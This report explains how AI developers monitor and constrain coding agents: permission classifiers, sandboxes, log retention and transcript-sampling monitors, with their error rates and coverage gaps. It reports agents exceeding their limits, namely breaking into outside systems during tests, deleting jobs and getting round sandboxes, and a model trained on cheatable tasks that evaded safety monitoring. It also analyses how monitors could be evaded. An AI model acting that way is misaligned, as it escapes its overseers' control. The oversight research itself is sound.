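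More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security (for instance by turning off logging), running code from untrusted sources, and bypassing review on shared systems. Users can add rules and say which outside services they trust. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

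### How often auto mode is wrong

Each decision has up to two steps. A fast filter, with instructions to block when in doubt, answers yes or no in a single token. If it flags the action, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both steps on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

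| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In 200 harmless actions, the filter alone would wrongly stop the agent 17 times on average, and adding the reasoning step would reduce that to 0.8. But the reasoning step also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, so misses on the overeager set more than double.

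The 17% figure is more important but less certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so the test omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

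When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it asks the user what to do, or ends the session if no user is available. Mistaken blocks would rarely trigger this, because if 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked, twenty blocks would take about 5,000 such actions. But an agent attempting something forbidden can also try again after a block. If the classifier caught 83% of attempts and judged each one independently, such an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. The judgements are unlikely to be fully independent, because the classifier reads the earlier tool calls each time.

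Apollo Research later tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of an outside stress test, reports that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which are never sent to the classifier. The share may be lower in ordinary work, because the test used ambiguous tasks and agents often edited files when the expected command-line tool was missing.

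Anthropic also compared real-world sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade them for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. The model's grades showed such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval as people typically use it, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also don't account for how often sessions of each kind were flagged.

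### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's counterpart, called Auto-review, depends more heavily on the sandbox. Codex runs most actions inside the sandbox without approval. When an action needs to go beyond the sandbox, for example to reach a blocked network address or edit a protected file, a separate agent decides whether to allow it in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature changes who reviews a request but does not expand what the sandbox allows. If the reviewer refuses, Codex must find a safer way or ask the user.

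OpenAI says that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*, reports that the reviewer catches 96.1% of malicious behaviour. That figure is secondhand, and because it covers malicious actions, it isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 83% catch rate for overeager actions.

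Claude Code's classifier evaluates shell commands whether or not a sandbox is in place. OpenAI states that Auto-review never checks commands the sandbox already permits, so an overly permissive sandbox also leaves more activity unreviewed. OpenAI reports in *Running Codex safely* that it combines the sandbox with approval rules and Auto-review in its own use of Codex.

Anthropic paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review on prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The result is weak evidence that auto mode itself stops attacks, because only 0.09% of attacks worked on recent Claude models even with all permission checks off (two of 2,160 attempts, if that average covers the same three models). Auto-review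 had more attacks to stop, since 19.03% succeeded against Codex with full access. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

Both products check actions one at a time, but a series of actions that each look acceptable can still cause harm. Auto mode's classifier partly addresses this because it has access to the earlier tool calls. When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the classifier also reviews everything the second agent did before passing the results back, though it can then only add a warning. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra also follows the whole conversation, but it does not hold actions back.

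### Review before code is merged

Code written by an agent can do harm long after the session ends. At Anthropic, people review the large majority of nontrivial code used directly for infrastructure or model development, but only some research code. A Claude model also reviews changes, mainly to infrastructure code. By April 2026 the company had switched this reviewer to Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

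Anthropic also runs automatic tests of security invariants, which are properties that must hold whatever else changes. For example, if two machines must never exchange network traffic, a test checks that they still can't after a change to the infrastructure code. A change that opens the connection will fail the test even if it looks harmless to a reviewer. The tests only protect properties that someone thought to specify.

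At OpenAI, an automated reviewer reads every pull request (a proposed code change). It can search the whole repository and run code, which OpenAI found improved both recall and precision. OpenAI then accepted slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that engineers will bypass a noisy tool. This tradeoff is sensible for ordinary bugs, which can usually be caught later, but less suitable for deliberate backdoors, since missing one may be enough to compromise the system.

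Reviewing a code change before it is merged allows more time than checking a single command, and the reviewer can compare the change's stated purpose with what the code does. However, this review protects only the shared code, and an agent may already have run its own version in an experiment. Research code also gets the least review, although that is where an agent would make changes to quietly weaken an experiment.

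### Checks during evaluations and training

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic relied largely on sandbox settings to contain models during evaluations. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a blocking classifier that Anthropic added after Claude models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

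This is stricter than auto mode, which lets the agent try another way. A test run is easier to give up than a customer's work. Cybersecurity tests also reward persistence, so a model that meets an obstacle is likely to look for a way round it. Anthropic now also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor runs continuously and end any that leave the agreed scope.

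Reinforcement learning needed a different version. A model in this training attempts tasks, receives a reward for success, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. A classifier that ends some runs changes which behaviour is rewarded. In an invented example, honest work on a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, while breaking out of the environment always succeeds unless the classifier catches it. The classifier catches 90% of clumsy break-outs and 50% of subtle ones. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a caught run earns nothing, the average reward is 0.1 for clumsy break-outs, 0.2 for honest work and 0.5 for subtle break-outs. Training then pushes the model towards subtle break-outs, and the share of break-outs the classifier catches falls from 90% towards 50%.

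Excluding runs from training when the model is caught would only partly help. Being caught would no longer count against the model, but training would still reinforce the break-outs that got through, and five times as many of the subtle ones get through. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but does not explain how. It paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built this version. Most training has resumed, but some environments remain paused until someone reviews them by hand or an updated classifier is ready.

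Developers can address the cause of breakout attempts by removing the rewards for them in training. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults, including tasks that a model could solve by cheating. To test the effects of such faults, it trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

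Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought, because the model could learn to hide its reasoning while behaving as before. It found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, and it has since added technical safeguards.

### What blocking costs and what it prevents

An automated check saves time compared with permission prompts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The check does add a delay and some computing to every action it evaluates. Anthropic describes the computing as a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and no longer charges subscribers on its individual and team plans for them. The reasoning step reuses nearly all of the input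 that the system has already processed for the fast filter, which reduces the computing needed.

False stops are manageable as long as the agent can carry on. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. An engineer there told Vorwerck that he switches back to checking each tool call by hand when an agent works on production systems. Anthropic likewise says auto mode does not replace careful human review on critical infrastructure.

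Blocking an action before it runs can prevent irreversible harm. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and auto mode blocked it. In another session, auto mode blocked commands that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. If these actions had gone through, a later review of the transcripts might have found both. Anthropic could then have restarted the training jobs at some expense, but it could not have made the report secret again.

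Some attacks leave no sign in the logs for a later reviewer to find. Anthropic notes that if a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out through a permitted connection, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore inspects tool results as they arrive, although this slows the agent down.

Checks that run before an agent acts have the clearest benefits against accidents and outside attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic said its blocking measures were not directly aimed at its sabotage scenarios. It used sandboxes or auto mode for its most autonomous internal agents but had tested neither against those scenarios. It thought Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, could probably get past at least one of these two measures, since the model had already got round earlier versions to do harmless things. Anthropic still expected the measures to make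 sabotage slightly less likely to succeed and harder to hide from offline monitoring.

Apollo's later tests of auto mode included attacks related to safety. But a blocking check would have little to block if a model deliberately did poor safety research, because the model might never need to run a forbidden command.

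## What is logged, how long it is kept and who can read it

Someone can catch an agent that quietly does poor safety research only by reading its work afterwards, so the developer must have kept a record. Monitors don't cover unrecorded work, and harm may be more common there than in recorded work. In two failures that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, a gap in the logs coincided with a gap in other safeguards.

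Anthropic does not routinely monitor everything it logs. Its offline monitors leave out some non-coding use by its staff, although it logs most of that use, according to passages of its August 2026 Risk Report quoted by thezvi. Anthropic can review those logs later if it finds a problem elsewhere.

What Anthropic keeps depends on where Claude is running:

| Where Claude runs | What Anthropic keeps |
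|---|---|
| Consumer plans, including Claude Code | Prompts and replies |
| Business use of its most capable models | Prompts and replies for at least 30 days, with exceptions for some customers |
| Business use of other models | Depends on the contract |
| Its own staff and their agents | Most traffic, but not every employee's |
| Evaluations and training environments | Transcripts, in the hundreds of millions |

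OpenAI likewise stores traffic from some business customers but not others. GovAI has asked developers to report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, since outsiders can't otherwise tell how much of the stored material they monitor.

### Zero data retention and the 30-day rule

Many businesses buy access to AI models under zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store their traffic. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models. From 9 June, it kept everything customers sent to these models, and everything the models wrote back, for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements.

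The rule first applied to Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same underlying model with more safeguards. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* also listed versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. Customers with zero-retention terms can keep those terms for other Claude models.

Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. Automated systems scan them, and a small set of approved reviewers can open any that are flagged. Each access goes into a log that reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the content or the law requires the company to keep it. The policy does not specify how long Anthropic keeps flagged content.

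### What a month of traffic can show

Anthropic's argument for storage is that a system can detect some campaigns, such as espionage or extortion, only by comparing many requests over time.

Stored requests are more useful the longer the developer keeps them. Suppose again that a classifier flags 1% of ordinary security requests and 3% of those in a disguised campaign, and that the campaign makes 1,000 requests over 90 days. If the developer keeps all the requests, it sees about 30 flags. Only about one in five million equally busy ordinary accounts would reach that number by chance. If it keeps requests for 30 days, it sees about 333 of the campaign's requests at a time, with about 10 flags. About one in 450 ordinary accounts would reach that number by chance. A month of data still gives a useful signal, but among a million equally busy customers, a threshold of 10 flags would also pick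 out about 2,000 innocent ones.

If a developer keeps the text of requests as well as a count of flags, reviewers can see what the flagged requests had in common and clear innocent customers, and the developer can later run a better classifier over the text. Keeping only the count would protect confidentiality much better.

Some of this detection protects the customers themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the report of that name, describes attackers who used a customer's stolen account or API key (the credential a program uses to reach the model) against that customer's own systems and staff. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

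Customers had practical and legal objections. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Banks, law firms and drug companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, so a reviewer at Anthropic may not be allowed to read a flagged conversation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that businesses generally accepted the security case but that many found the models difficult to use on these terms. The customers it quotes helped to design the replacement, so they are probably not the most dissatisfied.

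Anthropic dropped its retention requirement within three months. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat after pushback from businesses, and notes that it followed OpenAI's adoption of zero retention. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, still involves storing data, but customers can keep it in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them.

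This arrangement works well when a key is stolen or an employee goes rogue, because the customer wants to know. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the wrongdoer. Anthropic also doesn't explain in its announcement whether its systems can compare traffic stored by different customers, which would matter if an attacker spread a campaign across several customers.

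The new system was due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but Anthropic cannot read them afterwards. It can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

### Looking for patterns without reading conversations

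Anthropic also studies stored conversations with Clio, a system it described in December 2024. Clio uses Claude to summarise large numbers of conversations and reports only on groups of them, which limits what Anthropic's staff see.

In Clio, a model first writes a short description of each conversation, covering details such as the topic and task but leaving out anything identifying. Software then groups descriptions with similar meanings, and another model gives each group a title and summary, again without private information. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few users, and a final automated check looks for any remaining personal details. Analysts can then browse the groups, from broad themes such as programming down to narrower ones.

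Clio can find patterns that nobody defined in advance, which a classifier trained on a list of forbidden topics cannot. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam meant to influence search engines. Each request looked unremarkable, but Clio grouped the accounts together because their prompts had a similar structure. Staff may need to look at the individual accounts behind a group for enforcement, and Anthropic restricts who can do this.

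Clio's minimum group size protects privacy but also hides rare events. One person asking for help with a pathogen would not form a group, nor would one agent sabotaging one experiment. Disguised misuse is also hard to detect, because Clio's descriptions are based on what a conversation appears to be about. The requests in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign would probably have been placed in a large group about routine security testing. Clio can therefore supplement but not replace a monitor that reads individual transcripts, and both depend on stored text.

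### Gaps in Anthropic's own records

Confidentiality also limits monitoring of internal use. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that a fairly small minority of its employees had opted out of the monitor on internal Claude Code use. It gave the example of staff who use Claude Code with user data, which calls for privacy protections that the monitor could not yet provide. The reason is understandable, but a developer would especially want to monitor agents that work with user data.

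Anthropic also did not monitor the use of Claude Gov, a set of models trained to refuse fewer national-security requests. These models run in Amazon's cloud regions for secret and top-secret work, and every user needs a security clearance and an accredited network. The customer may keep its own records, but Anthropic had less oversight of these more permissive models than of its ordinary ones and had to rely on the vetting of users to compensate.

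Developers may also find it hard to reconstruct sessions from traffic that reaches the model directly through the API. An agent calls the model once for each step, and each call arrives as a separate request. In a known scaffold such as Claude Code, the developer can label the requests that belong to one session. Without such labels, it may be unable to link them. Each request usually includes the conversation so far, so the last one may contain most of the session. However, many scaffolds shorten the history when it grows long, and an agent that hands work to a second agent starts a new conversation. A monitor may then read a step without the earlier ones that make it suspicious.

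Anthropic's August report describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks and also ran unmonitored. People noticed when one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It says that newer blocking controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but that offline monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

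Anthropic says it aims to collect and keep logs of all critical AI development work in one place, and to have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It plans to do this before its models can greatly speed up AI research. The plan is part of a list of measures that thezvi judges the company is not close to completing.

### Eleven months of contractor traffic

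Anthropic also uses outside vendors whose workers converse with its models and rate the answers to provide training feedback. Anthropic first deployed its classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they blocked nothing on the platforms these workers used. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. The vendors had vetted the workers, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for.

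The cause was a single setting, intended only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and the logging of the classifiers' flags. Either fault alone would have been easier to notice. Flags would have accumulated in the review system if only blocking had been off, and workers who tested the limits would have run into refusals if only logging had been off.

The setting had not affected the transcripts, so Anthropic could still check them. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served both good and harmful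 purposes.

The review is good evidence against widespread or blatant misuse. It is weaker evidence against misuse by a careful individual, partly because a red-teamer's real questions would look like part of the job. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 34% chance of including at least one of them, and a reader might not have recognised it.

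Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it expects a person would need sustained help over weeks to build a weapon. Thezvi agrees that longer use is more dangerous but objects that a single conversation could greatly help an attacker who is stuck on one particular step.

Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report while the setting was still in place, and had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. It also concluded that similar undiscovered faults are more likely than it had thought. This conclusion seems right, because the company had tested its classifiers at length against people trying to evade them while a large body of traffic bypassed them.

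In a separate incident on the same kind of platform, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Claude Mythos Preview without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. It then used its logs to check what the contractors had done.

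### Searching 481 million transcripts

The contractor review was possible because Anthropic had kept eleven months of conversations. Later in 2026, the company ran a much larger search after finding that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

In July, Anthropic did a quick first search for evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, staff found another set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. One of these runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

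Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and others from reinforcement learning environments, agents that had worked for other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic first filtered for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. This left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed all of them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

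The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to estimate recall well. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since all came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. The first stage could have missed a run that reached the internet without leaving an address in its transcript. Network traffic records would help find such runs, because they show which connections a machine made, whatever the transcript contains.

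The January incident also shows why developers may want to keep internal records for much longer than a month. Staff found it about seven months after it happened, and under a 30-day rule the transcript would already have been deleted.

However, Anthropic did not start reviewing its stored evaluation transcripts until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, as Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives pointed out in a letter to the company. The earliest incident known at that time dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. It also returned to an earlier question about evidence other than transcripts, noting that one model's reasoning had led it to conclude that it was in a simulation.

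Complete transcripts also let investigators run experiments that a summary or a list of flags would not allow. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the stored runs, changed the evidence available to them, and observed whether they acted differently. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack to the Claude Opus 4.7 transcript, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

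## Monitors that read internal agents' transcripts

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts once, after something had gone wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI also routinely run monitors over their own agents' transcripts soon after the agents have acted, and pass a small number to people. Anthropic's main monitor reads a sample of the traffic, and later stages discard most of what it flags. OpenAI monitors nearly all of its internal coding traffic.

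### One step through Anthropic's pipeline

Suppose again that an engineer asks an agent to fix a failed data-processing job. The agent switches off a validation check so that the job will finish, and nothing blocks the command. The model's prompt for this step contains its instructions and everything that has happened so far in the session. The model responds with a completion, which contains its reasoning and the command. In the system that Anthropic described in April 2026, two monitors running on Claude Opus 4.6 could read this step afterwards.

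The completion-only monitor receives the agent's reasoning and command but none of the conversation before them. In the most common agent scaffolds, it reads every completion in which the agent reasoned first, for most employees. In other traffic, it reads 5% of such completions that show signs of tool use. This monitor can catch an agent that writes that it is disabling the check to hide a failure. But if the agent writes only that it is tidying the configuration, the monitor has no record that the engineer had asked for the check to stay on.

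The prompt-and-completion monitor reads a step together with everything before it, so it can judge the step in context. In common scaffolds, it reads 25% of the steps that contain a consequential tool call. It also reads 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use, 0.02% of all traffic, and everything the completion-only monitor flags.

Reading the whole conversation at every step would take a lot of compute, because the prompt keeps growing. If each step adds one unit of text, reading only the completions of a 100-step run means reading at most 100 units. Reading the full prompt and completion at every step means reading 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units, and a 25% sample reduces that to about 1,260. Reading the finished transcript once would take only 100 units, but the developer would need to know which requests belong to the same session and when that session has ended.

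If either monitor flags the step, it goes to a second stage. A filter first removes common kinds of false alarm, which make up about 95% of the prompt-and-completion monitor's flags. A tool then summarises what is left, summarises the summaries, and picks out the most worrying actions. This brings about 30 summaries a week to a researcher's attention. In all, AI control researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. They study how to keep an AI system safe even if it is trying to get round its safeguards.

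The second stage prioritizes the kinds of sabotage in Anthropic's threat model. A monitor flagged two cases in which Claude Mythos Preview had mistakenly deleted large numbers of cluster jobs, but neither case reached a reader, probably because of this priority.

### Four reports in ten months

Anthropic's pipeline was much simpler in the summer of 2025. A single monitor, usually running on the same model as the agent, checked 10% of Claude Code's edits and commands. Anthropic set the threshold so high that only about ten of some 50,000 actions a week crossed it, and a researcher reviewed those.

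A new model got closer attention at first. When Claude Opus 4 went into internal use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reviewed more than 95% of the roughly 15,000 transcripts from the first week, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious ones.

By February 2026, Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.5 to check at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. The sampling had hardly changed, but the monitor's threshold was now low enough to flag about 10,000 cases a week, roughly a thousand times as many as before. This was practical only because Anthropic had added a second stage. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 classifier removed common false positives, a tool running on the same model summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

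In the April system, Anthropic raised the main sampling rate from 10% to 25%, added the completion-only monitor and began to sample traffic outside the common scaffolds. Anthropic also changed the prompt-and-completion monitor to reason before giving its verdict, instead of answering immediately. This improved its results on most of Anthropic's tests, but the share of internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%, so the second stage had about three times as much traffic to sort.

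The rates were the same in the August report, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The prompt-and-completion monitor had moved to Claude Opus 4.8, while the completion-only monitor still ran on Opus 4.6. Anthropic applied the 0.02% rate inconsistently.

| Report | Actions sampled by the main monitor | Model behind the main monitor | Read by people each week |
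|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 10%, in Claude Code | Usually the agent's own model | About 10 flagged actions |
| February 2026 | At least 10%, in Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | About 20 transcripts, plus summaries |
| April 2026 | 25%, in common scaffolds | Opus 4.6 | About 50 transcripts |
| August 2026 | 25%, in common scaffolds | Opus 4.8 | About 50 transcripts |

The August report covers events up to 15 July. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It did not give sampling rates for the newly covered traffic. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. This had happened on the cluster where an unmonitored agent deleted other people's jobs.

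Internal monitoring matters more for a model that is never released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has such a model, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Customers also report strange behaviour in released models through feedback buttons, emails and social media, but Anthropic has only its own monitors and employees to detect it in an internal model.

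### What a sampling rate means for a whole run

A rate of 25% sounds low, but agents take many actions, and a monitor that reads one of them also reads what came before. Suppose the monitor samples each of k actions independently at rate s. It skips any one action with probability 1 − s and all of them with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance that it reads at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Sampling rate | 1 action | 10 actions | 100 actions |
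|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

If the monitor samples 25% of actions, it will read some part of nearly every run of ordinary length, but if it samples 0.2%, a run would need about 350 actions to have an even chance of any part being read.

The table is too optimistic about harmful actions, because only samples taken at or after a harmful action can reveal it. If the harmful action is the last of ten, the chance of such a sample at a 25% rate is 25%. If it is equally likely to be any of the ten, the average chance is 72%. The formula also doesn't apply to the completion-only monitor where it samples at 5%, because each sample contains only one completion and the harmful one itself must be sampled.

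In the common scaffolds, the completion-only monitor makes up for some of this by sending each step it flags to the prompt-and-completion monitor. Suppose it flags 70% of harmful completions (an invented figure). If the last of ten actions is harmful, the prompt-and-completion monitor fails to read it only when it is neither sampled nor flagged. The chance of that is 0.75 × 0.30, or about 23%, so the prompt-and-completion monitor reads the harmful action about 77% of the time instead of 25%.

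Independent sampling also assumes that every action could be sampled. Some sessions are outside the monitoring system entirely, for instance because an employee has opted out, so none of their actions can be sampled, however long the agent works. If one session in ten is outside the system, the average chance of sampling at least one of ten actions at a 25% rate falls from 94% to 85%. Scaffolds that shorten a long history create another gap, because a later sample may no longer include the early steps.

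Actual coverage is lower than the formula suggests for long runs. According to the security commentary, about half of the tokens in agent scaffolds reach the prompt-and-completion monitor at some point. At a 25% rate, the formula would give that figure if only two or three more eligible actions followed a typical passage before the run ended or the history was cut.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" mainly because of tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran itself, and Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published. This casts doubt on the same commentary's claim that the cyber incidents behind the higher rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's monitors read internal traffic, so a higher sampling rate for that traffic would probably have made no difference.

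thezvi raises a related doubt about Anthropic's claim that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving, since it overlooked evaluation runs with internet access until it went looking for them. That failure is better evidence about coverage than about the monitors' judgement. In April, Anthropic had said that the pipeline did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. It used separate monitors for training.

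### Gaps that an agent might predict

When monitoring samples at random, an agent can't know which of its actions will be read, but fixed gaps in coverage can be predictable. Anthropic acknowledged in April that an AI with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the uncovered use, and that there were simple ways to disable monitoring in its setup. It left the details out of the public report to keep them out of search results and training data.

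Anthropic argues that these gaps currently work like a fixed reduction in recall rather than weaknesses that a model would deliberately exploit. When it asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses, none named the real ones. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the pipeline and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

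This argument holds only as long as the models don't learn about the monitoring. Anthropic concedes that the system relies significantly on security by obscurity and would work less well if someone had poisoned a model's training data with the relevant information, though it considers such poisoning very unlikely. But an agent that works on the company's own code may also learn about the monitoring through that work, and each new generation of models is better at inferring information it hasn't been given.

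Anthropic also argues that incomplete coverage may be enough because a model that tried sabotage would probably try more than once. Suppose a model attacks with probability p at each of n good opportunities, independently each time. The chance of exactly one attack is

n·p·(1 − p)^(n − 1)

The probability of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, and this maximum approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. So when n is large, even a model attacking at this rate would attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time.

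However, the 63% includes the cases in which the model never attacks, where there is nothing to catch. At this rate, and with many opportunities, the model never attacks in 37% of cases, attacks once in 37% and attacks more than once in 26%. It attacks just once in 58% of the cases in which it attacks at all, and that share would be larger at a lower rate. The calculation doesn't support the claim that a model which attacks once will probably attack again without another reason to expect a high rate, for example that the model's plan requires many harmful steps.

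In August, Anthropic made a similar argument about reasoning. As thezvi summarises it, a model would have to think about sabotage so much before it first succeeded that a monitor would catch it at least once. He doubts that such thoughts would stand out from the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

### From flags to readers

Pistillo and colleagues put the number of flags in Anthropic's system at about 100,000 a week. If the filter removes 95% of them, as it did in April, about 5,000 remain, and people read about 50. The summarising tool therefore selects about one in a hundred of the cases that two automated stages have already marked as suspicious.

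The monitors have been tested much more than the later stages that process their flags. To test the second stage on flags from the prompt-and-completion monitor, Anthropic planted five artificial attacks in one day's traffic to see how many would be passed on. By April, it had not done the same for flags from the completion-only monitor. Anthropic also regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

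Fifty transcripts a week is at most one in a million of those Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces. Checking so few at random would be almost useless, so the value of the review depends almost entirely on whether the automated stages choose the right 50.

A developer could pay people to read more transcripts. If each took 20 minutes to check (an invented figure), reading all 5,000 cases left after the filter would take about 40 people working full time. That is a substantial team, but small compared with a system running tens of thousands of agents at once. Most of what the reviewers read would probably be harmless, and their attention might decline, as with permission prompts.

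Human readers also mistakenly clear cases that a monitor flagged correctly. In a related process at Anthropic, the review of training environments, reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### What happens after a person finds something

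When Anthropic's staff find strange behaviour, they report it on the company's internal Slack and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They are more likely to set up a well-staffed effort for a major problem, as they did with the task force on reward hacking (models exploiting flaws in a task to earn a reward without doing the work). They are less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but a first attempt at sabotage might also look like that kind of failure.

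After an investigation, staff can undo what the agent did, then search for similar actions by other agents and undo those too. They can close the security gap or adjust a monitor in the short term, and change the training process in the longer term. Anthropic also expects to use the incidents in research on root causes and may tell the public about them.

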